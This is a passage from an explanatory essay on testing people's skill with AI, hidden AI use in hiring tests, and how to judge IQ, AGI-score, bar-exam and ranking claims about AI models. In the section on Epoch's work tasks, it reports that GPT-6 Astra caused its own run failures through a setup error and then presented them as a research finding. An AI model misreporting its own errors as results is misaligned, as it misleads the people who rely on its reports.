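The results also depended on which low-effort strategy the copier used. Judged on the work alone, ten of the 16 questions in the main set were acceptable against a copier who pastes everything once. Only three of those ten remained acceptable in every condition against stronger strategies, such as pasting the task in pieces or relaying each new message to the AI. Two of those three were safe by design and had no runs. A designer can make a question safe in this way by requiring an action that a copier never takes, such as stopping an automated process. Providing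 new information midway also defeats a copier who pasted everything at the start, but not one who keeps pasting.

The test's other defence is to turn the AI off after candidates submit their work and ask them short questions about what the work says or does. An answer is right if it describes the work correctly, even when the work itself is wrong, so the test can measure the quality of the work separately from whether candidates know what they submitted. Peh and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code passed every test. They describe the test's questions as a local version of Salomon's "effects of", but remembering a document from ten minutes ago doesn't show lasting learning. The questions may also favour people who read and write fluently.

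In November the designers graded 155 runs of the simplest copying strategy, submitting the model's answers unedited, on 12 questions. One run passed, 85 reached only the basic level, and 69 fell below that. If the runs were independent draws, the true pass rate would be below about 3%. But the designers had revised questions against the same model until it failed them, an AI assistant had read and marked the low-effort runs, and no real candidates took part. The result shows that it is possible to write questions that this model's unedited answers fail. It doesn't show how impatient applicants would do if they used the model more cleverly.

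Under this scoring, an applicant who does the task perfectly without using the AI fails, because the attempt gives no evidence of skill with AI. That follows from the construct, but an employer who only wants good summaries would be turning away someone who writes them.

### Solo ability and collaborative ability

Researchers can test whether skill with AI is distinct from ordinary ability. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an experiment with 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone, then nine more with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. The statistical model estimates a solo ability and a collaborative ability for each person, and lets each question's difficulty differ with and without AI. This separates the part of the gain from using AI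 that is due to the question from the part that is due to the person.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 71% | 39% |
| People alone | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Estimated gain for people from working with the AI | 24 points | 16 points |
| Change if everyone had copied the AI | +15.5 points | −16.5 points |

According to the last row, which follows from the first two, copying GPT-4o would have produced about two thirds of the 24-point gain. Copying Llama would have lowered people's scores, but their scores rose by 16 points, so they must have been doing something other than copying.

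Strong collaborators may mostly have been good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If people's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always recognised the right answer when either of them had it would gain about 17 points with Llama and 32 with GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann count such choices as synergy, because deciding whom to believe is part of the collaboration. They also looked for gains beyond choosing, and found that people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, by about as much as a rise from a 50% to a 69% chance of success. On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, strong collaborators beat the limit for perfect choosing by 7 points, but the 95% interval nearly reaches zero (0.2 to 13.5). The AI's results alone also depend on the experimenters' prompt. A person may get a right answer out of the model by rewording the question,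 which is a real contribution but hardly joint reasoning.

In a contrasting older experiment, 1,621 people gave 65,840 answers. An AI showed them its recommendation with an explanation, and they couldn't reply. Two of the three tasks involved judging the sentiment of a text, and the third was logical reasoning. People with the AI's advice did better on average than either people or the AI alone, but almost all the gain came from deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Those with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew whether to trust the AI's answer or their own.

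This shows that the method doesn't always find synergy. It is weaker evidence that conversation explains the difference, since the tasks, AI systems and people also differed. To isolate the effect of conversation, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same questions and the same AI, and let a randomly chosen half converse with it.

A statistical model with separate solo and collaborative abilities predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one ability, which is evidence that the two are distinct. Solo and collaborative ability correlated at 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54) in the full sample, and at 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79) among people who had answered six questions alone. Even if the correlation were 0.79, 38% of the variance in collaborative ability would be unrelated to solo ability.

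The jump from 0.34 to 0.64 is a bit worrying, because the statistical model is meant to allow for measurement error, so the correlation between the abilities themselves shouldn't depend on how many questions people answered. Three questions are very few for measuring anyone's ability, and with twenty the correlation might be higher still. Two distinct abilities still seem more likely than one, but how distinct they are is uncertain.

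People's performance also varied less with AI than without it. Riedl and Weidmann report a 59% reduction in variance, or about 35% in standard deviation. Some of this reduction is a ceiling effect, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that good collaborators are better at working out what the AI knows. Woolley's team made a similar argument about social perceptiveness in human groups. Language models rated people's prompts for signs of this skill. The ratings predicted how well people performed with AI more strongly than how well they performed without it, where the link was not clearly different from zero. But the ratings came from the same prompts that produced the AI's answers, so they may partly reflect general skill at writing prompts. Riedl and Weidmann say they can't establish a cause.

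### When the AI rarely fails

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the questions came from MMLU, on which today's best models make few mistakes. If a model gets 97% of such questions right, the floor formula implies that each question keeps about 1.5% of its information for people with an even chance of doing the human part. A test would then need about 66 times as many questions to measure them as precisely. Nearly everyone would score close to 97%, and most of the few who scored lower would have overruled the AI.

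Riedl and Weidmann expect stronger models to make collaborative skill more valuable, because in their data the skill helped slightly more on questions that the AI tended to get right. They measured this difference in log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 100%. On their estimates, an extra standard deviation of collaborative skill raises a 50% chance of success to about 66%. Starting from 97%, it adds less than 2 points, even including the extra benefit of the skill with a stronger AI. So the 16- and 24-point gains, which compare people with their own solo scores, are little guide to what a person would add to a current model on these questions.

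The skill could still matter on harder work where current models fail, but it is less clear whether it would be the same skill. With a weak model, much of the job is catching errors. With GPT-4o, the AI's advice was correct in most cases where people dropped a right answer for a wrong one. However, people's collaborative ability on questions the AI could solve correlated at 0.80 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.96) with their ability on questions it couldn't, which favours a single skill. Testing it with a current model would require questions with a low AI floor, which the trials of the SIAA Standard suggest are hard to write.

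### Hidden AI use in hiring tests

Many employers let applicants take ability tests at home without supervision. If some of them secretly use AI, the employer has solo scores for some people and joint scores for others, and has no way to tell which is which.

Unsupervised testing used to work fairly well. *Comparing proctored and unproctored cognitive ability testing in high stakes personnel selection* found that supervised and unsupervised scores agreed closely, with no substantial sign of widespread cheating. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (2025) found that all but one of its ability tests measured the same thing with and without supervision, so that average scores were comparable. The exception was the short-term memory test, where people had photographed the screen or taken notes.

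AI makes cheating far easier. Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025) reports that a model newer than GPT-4 did very well on commercial tests for graduate jobs, and concludes that few if any unsupervised tests remain safe. Later that year, Liu (2025) found that models that read images scored only at the median on a visual ability test, but the best models have since become much better at picture puzzles.

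Applicants' average scores have nevertheless hardly changed. *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool, 2026) compared applicants' results on two cognitive tests and a personality test before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were close to zero and went in both directions. The test company Deeper Signals reports that the data covered over a million applicants and 27 months on each side of the release. It also says the researchers credit the test format, because a tight time limit leaves little time to copy questions into another program.

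AI use can change who passes a test while barely moving the average score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants use AI and gain a full standard deviation. The average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, which most researchers would call negligible. But if the cut-off is set so that the top 10% of honest applicants pass, 95 of them pass along with about 20 of the AI users, who make up 17% of everyone who passes.

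The 27 months also ended in about February 2025, and AI use seems to have grown since. *The "Synthetic Talent" Surge* (Robie, 2026) reports that the share of applicants who admitted using AI on unsupervised assessments rose from 3% to 23.3% in twelve months. The full study, *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026), makes the rise look less certain. In 2024, fewer than 3% reported using AI alone, but up to 19% reported using it with other aids such as search engines. If the 23.3% for 2025 includes such combined use, the increase was small.

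Podium's *Many cheat few succeed*, based on more than 106,000 test sessions, reports that about 1 in 5 unsupervised candidates showed signs of attempted cheating, but about 1 in 20 gained a meaningful advantage. Podium sells assessments, so it has an interest in reporting that few candidates gain from cheating.

Employers need test scores to predict how well people do the job, but there appears to be no published field study of whether they still do when applicants use AI. Robie and colleagues found no systematic relation between AI use and applicants' scores for "potential job fit", but those scores are themselves predictions, not measures of job performance. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, argue by analogy with coaching that AI use could improve prediction in some circumstances and harm it in others. Mirowska, in *A Consideration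 of Immediate and Long‐Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, replies that AI use may undermine prediction if employers don't give it proper thought.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the harm. Suppose honest scores correlate at $r$ with job performance, and a share $q$ of applicants, who are no better or worse at the job than the rest, all get the AI's score, $h$ standard deviations above the honest average. The correlation falls to

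$$r' = r\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+qh^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.30$ and $h = 1.5$, the correlation falls to 0.28 if 5% use AI and to 0.21 if 23.3% do. The loss would be smaller if AI users' scores still depended partly on their own ability, or if the job involved the same AI and the people who used it well in the test also used it well at work. This applies Cronbach and Meehl's coaching rule to job performance instead of schoolwork. The loss would be larger if the least able applicants were the most likely to cheat. Detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.21 would take about 1,800 hires tested under supervision and about 1,800 tested without it, all followed until someone could rate their work. These requirements may explain why nobody has done such a study.

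Employers can make up for some of the loss by attracting more applicants. Richard Landers and Paul Sackett simulated this in work that The Psychologist described before AI assistants existed. Doubling the number of applicants restored the true ability of those selected even when 70% cheated, provided that cheating had a modest effect and was only mildly related to ability. Having more applicants would help much less if the AI users all scored near the maximum, because the employer would then be choosing among them almost at random.

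Warning people is cheaper. In the randomised trial by Robie and colleagues, a screen about the consequences of using AI cut reported use from 23.3% to 10.6%. In the calculation above, that reduction would raise the correlation from 0.21 to about 0.25. However, applicants reported their own use, and those who had just read the warning had a good reason not to admit it.

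## Judging a claim about AI capability that rests on a human test

The public usually hears about test scores as claims about what an AI can do. Four are especially common: that a model with an IQ of 136 is smarter than 99% of people, that a profile of human abilities shows how close AI is to general intelligence, that a model that passes a professional exam can do the job, and that one model is more capable than another. Kane's method of listing inferences also works on these claims. A reader writes out every step between the answers and the claim, then looks for the evidence behind each. A claim can be doubtful even when each step is plausible. If it needs five inferences and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 33% chance that all five are right.

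### An IQ of 136

Several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles. On a bell curve, 136 is higher than 99% of people. To conclude that the model is smarter than those people, one has to accept that

- the model had not seen the puzzles,
- it would do about as well on other puzzles of the same kind,
- 99% of people would score lower on these puzzles,
- the same score reflects the same reasoning ability in a model as in a person, and
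- reasoning about patterns can stand for intelligence as a whole.

Keeping the puzzles private is decent evidence that the model had not seen them. The model would probably do well on similar puzzles, though not exactly as well. If the private test has 35 puzzles on the usual three-point scale, a score of 136 means 30 right answers. The standard error would then be about 6 IQ points, so the score is compatible with anything from 124 to 148.

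The comparison with people has much less evidence to support it. No norm group appears to have taken the private puzzles, so the 99% figure depends on the puzzle author's judgment of how hard they are. Nor has anyone shown that such puzzles relate to ability in the same way in models and people.

Even among people, a high score on pattern puzzles predicts a less exceptional overall IQ. If a matrix test correlates at 0.7 with overall IQ, people who score 136 on it have an average IQ of 125, because 0.7 × 36 is about 25. An IQ of 125 is still higher than that of 95% of the population. But the 0.7 applies to people, and nobody has a comparable figure for how a model's matrix score relates to the rest of what people call intelligence.

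### A profile of human abilities as a measure of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of narrow tests by trying to cover the full range of mental abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, scores each out of 10, and calls the total out of 100 an AGI score. Kevin McGrew, who helped to build the theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

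Each ability splits into narrower ones with their own points. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for inferring a rule from feedback. A grader reads each task's description, looks at the examples and tests the model by hand, using better tests as they become available. Because there is no fixed set of questions, the score is harder to train for, but two careful graders may disagree.

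| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve an algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
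| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; don't make up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scores of zero for storing memories show the advantage of this approach over an IQ test. Such a test would not have revealed this gap in GPT-5, because it leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has.

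Still, reading 57% as a distance from general intelligence requires three more inferences. One is that the ten abilities cover general intelligence. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from factor analysis of how people differ, and an ability in which people hardly differ produces no factor. The theory could therefore miss abilities that all people have and an AI lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues added some tasks of this kind, but the theory gives no way to check that they found them all.

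Another inference is that each ability indicates intelligence in machines because it does in people. Speed is the clearest counterexample. People who do simple tasks quickly tend to do well on other tests, but small models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*). On a test that scores speed, a developer could gain points by releasing a smaller, less able model.

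The last inference, that the points add up to a distance, depends on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but 50% if working memory and the two kinds of long-term memory counted double instead. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

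Adding also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5 from 57% to about 24%. A penalty creates its own problems, as a simple one shows. If $s_i$ is the share of points earned on ability $i$, the geometric mean is

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i\right)^{1/10}.$$

GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because one of its ten shares is 0. If it earned a single point for storing memories, its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 49%. The same profile can therefore put GPT-5 at 57% or 0% of the way to AGI, depending on how the scores are combined, and the human data behind the theory can't show which method is right.

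The scores don't support a forecast of when a model will reach 100% either. None of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025 came from storing memories, which is worth 10 points. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but it provides no information about when a model will gain those 10 points.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits this definition with naming its comparison group precisely but objects that it does not state whether prompted performance is enough. The answer affects the memory score. A chatbot that saves notes in a file and rereads them may recall the address even though its weights have learned nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on work that takes weeks of accumulated context. That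 may be right when the test taker is the weights alone, but for a company that buys the chatbot with its notes file, the test taker is the two together, and the notes should count.

GPT-5's 57% is the share of points it earned, not a percentile, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults. Many well-educated adults would score below 100%, since a full score requires calculus, knowledge of Iran's government and an ear for music. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% means mastery of all the tested abilities, which is more than a college degree guarantees.

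Nobody appears to have published full scores for the models of late 2026. At least one of GPT-5's scores, the one for reasoning, no longer describes the best models. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles as tests of reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in that series. Full marks for reasoning would raise GPT-5's total by only 3 points, to 60%, so a current model's score depends mostly on memory, vision and hearing, which someone would have to retest.

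Other definitions of AGI can lead to different conclusions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. A model could meet that definition even if it remembered nothing between sessions, as long as most of the tasks fit into one session.

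The profile does support a list of strengths and gaps for a particular model, and sometimes a ranking of models. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it ranks higher under any weighting of them.

### Passing an exam and doing the job

New questions and blind marking can establish that a model passes a professional exam, as three of eight models did in the study of the Thai bar exam. To conclude that these models could work as lawyers, we must also infer that the exam covers enough of the job and that the models have whatever else the job needs.

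For a human graduate, much of that evidence comes from years of study and supervised practice, and the rest comes from ordinary human life. Examiners don't check, for example, whether a candidate can remember what a client said last week. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had made up. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates that a closed-book essay hardly tests one part of legal work, which is making sure that a case exists.

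To close the gap, someone has to grade models on a sample of real work. Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and only a score of 100% counts as good enough to hand the task over. The October round had 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every result.

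A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still produce no acceptable work, because acceptable work must meet all of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. If its chance of meeting each requirement is 65%, it meets all ten 1% of the time. At 82% this rises to 14%, and at 97% to 74%. Real requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others, but the calculation shows how a model can improve a great deal before anyone accepts its work unedited, and how quickly acceptance could then rise.

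The models also made mistakes that exams seldom catch. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. In the November round, models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important results and preferred their own output to better human work. They did reach a professional level in places, such as when two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

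No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models can do, the models will fail the rest. So the study shows that leading models failed to meet Epoch's standard on a good deal of its work, but not that they could do none of it.

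It also does not show that benchmark scores are useless for predicting work. All six were leading models, and a correlation shrinks when the test takers are nearly alike. If benchmark scores and work quality correlated at 0.8 across all models, the correlation would be only about 0.32 in a group whose benchmark scores varied a quarter as much. Benchmarks are reliable for choosing between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, but much less useful for choosing between this month's top two.

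### Which model is more capable

The 17-point gap is striking because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale. Models can tie on a combined scale when each is stronger in different areas. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, led Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it on programming.

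| Measure | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering only, same models | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch's own work, same models | 65% | 65% |
| Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 | 65% | 82% |

A lead of 2 points on the index is smaller than its uncertainty. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, a score of 161 with a 90% interval from 159 to 164, and the intervals for other top models are about as wide. By late October, its estimate for Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, a change as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. If both took the same benchmarks, comparing them benchmark by benchmark would be more precise.)

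The 17-point difference is also uncertain. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference has a standard error of 6 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation was 30 points, the standard error is 9 points, and chance is harder to rule out.

Another sample of work puts the two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, although it calls the model bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Both rankings can be right because they cover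 different work.

Even a single benchmark can hide such a choice. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 80% in law and 90% in chemistry, and model B gets 85% and 70%. Averaged over all these questions, B leads by 82.8% to 81.5%. If the two subjects count equally, A leads by 85% to 77.5%. Law counts nearly six times as much as chemistry in the first average only because it has more questions, not because anyone decided it was more important.

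A writer can call one model "more capable" than another without further detail only if it does at least as well as the other on everything that matters to the reader, as GPT-5 did against GPT-4. Otherwise, the writer has to say which tasks the model does better.

### An invalid score is not a low score

It is tempting to conclude from all these failed inferences that the models are weaker than their scores suggest. That is another inference, and it needs evidence as well. A score changes the odds that a model is able to do something by a likelihood ratio:

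$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{able})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{not able})}.$$

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 70% chance that a model can handle claims. If 90% of models that can handle claims and 30% of those that can't would pass a certain exam, a pass multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the chance to 88%. Then the insurer learns that the answers were online, so that models of both kinds would pass 90% of the time. A pass then leaves the odds unchanged, and the chance returns to 70%. It doesn't drop below 70%, because the availability of the answers isn't evidence that the model can't handle claims.

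Human tests can also understate a model's ability, for example when the model can't make out the picture or reaches the highest possible score.

A model can do much in mathematics that no IQ test would reveal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-open problems. Judging a proof does not require a norm group or measurement invariance, because mathematicians or a computer can check every step. The model also cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

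A claim about capability still depends on who took the test. If mathematicians guided the model, a proof shows what they and the model could do together. A single proof also doesn't show how often they would succeed with other problems, or how well the model would do at different work. GPT-6 Astra helped with open problems, but it also averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and mistook its own setup error for a finding.

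### Alternatives to human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving AI human tests and develop tests for AI instead. Olawale Salaudeen co-authored both that proposal and the AGI definition built on human batteries. A test for AI would start from the ways models differ. Making up facts is a good candidate. As Wang, Jiang and colleagues note, this is common in language models but may be confined to a small group of people with neurological conditions, so human batteries have no reason to measure it. The test maker would then write questions, try them on a sample of models, and check that the scores are consistent and predict something that matters, such as user satisfaction.

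The hardest part of building a test for AI is getting the sample, because test makers need many independent models and have to start again as new ones replace them. Such a test would also give no comparison with people, which is what most readers of an IQ claim want to know. If a ranking of models is enough, ordinary benchmarks may do. Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a benchmark with new questions, even though the scores change, but only for models trained on the same data.

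A new test can also be invalid without anyone noticing if its makers check it against other invalid tests. Suppose they say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If those benchmarks measure how much computation went into training, so does the new test, and the agreement is not evidence that it measures general intelligence.

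In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity. On the causal account, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning is a real attribute and differences in it cause differences in scores, which assumes a lot about what is inside a language model. The inferential account requires a good argument for each interpretation of a score but gives less guidance on what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, the web of laws around a construct, as a way to avoid both problems.

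For reasoning in language models, a network might include the predictions that changing the names in a problem does not change the score, that training on one kind of puzzle also helps with an unfamiliar game, and that the reasoning score predicts planning errors better than a vocabulary score does. Any of these could be false, whereas the prediction that one benchmark will correlate with another nearly always comes true.

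Testing a network takes a lot of data. If reasoning scores correlate at 0.3 with planning performance after controlling for vocabulary, a study would need about 86 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, and there may not be that many. Networks can also be too hard to refute. When a prediction fails, researchers can blame the test, the theory or the criterion task, so they can keep a loosely specified network after almost any result.

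Sampling the work directly avoids most of this, because the only inference is from the sampled tasks to the rest of the same work. But each result takes far more resources. Kan and colleagues needed 14 outside partners to supply their tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The test covered only that one human technique, and the best attempt achieved 15% of its gains after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

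Results from a small sample of tasks have a wide margin of error. Even if Epoch's 11 tasks had been drawn at random from all its work, failing all 11 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%. The results also go out of date with each new model, and they may not apply to another employer with different standards. An insurer deciding whether to let a model summarise claims could still test it on 50 of the insurer's own claims, with the names removed and the summaries graded by people who don't know which ones the model wrote. The results would be more useful to the insurer than any IQ score. Networks and tests made for AI are better suited to researchers who want to know why models succeed, or to predict how they will do at work nobody has sampled yet.

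### A checklist

1. Name the test taker: the model and its version, its tools, the number of attempts and any human help.
2. Find out whether the questions were new to it.
3. If the claim mentions people, find out which people took the same questions, and under what conditions.
4. Look for evidence that the questions relate to the ability in the same way in models and people.
5. Read the separate scores before the total, and see whether other reasonable weights would change the conclusion.
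6. Look for results on the work that the claim is about.
7. Cut the claim back to the last inference that has evidence.

The checklist reduces the claim "GPT-5.6 has an IQ of 136 and is smarter than 99% of people" to "In July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 scored higher than any earlier model on one set of unpublished pattern puzzles."
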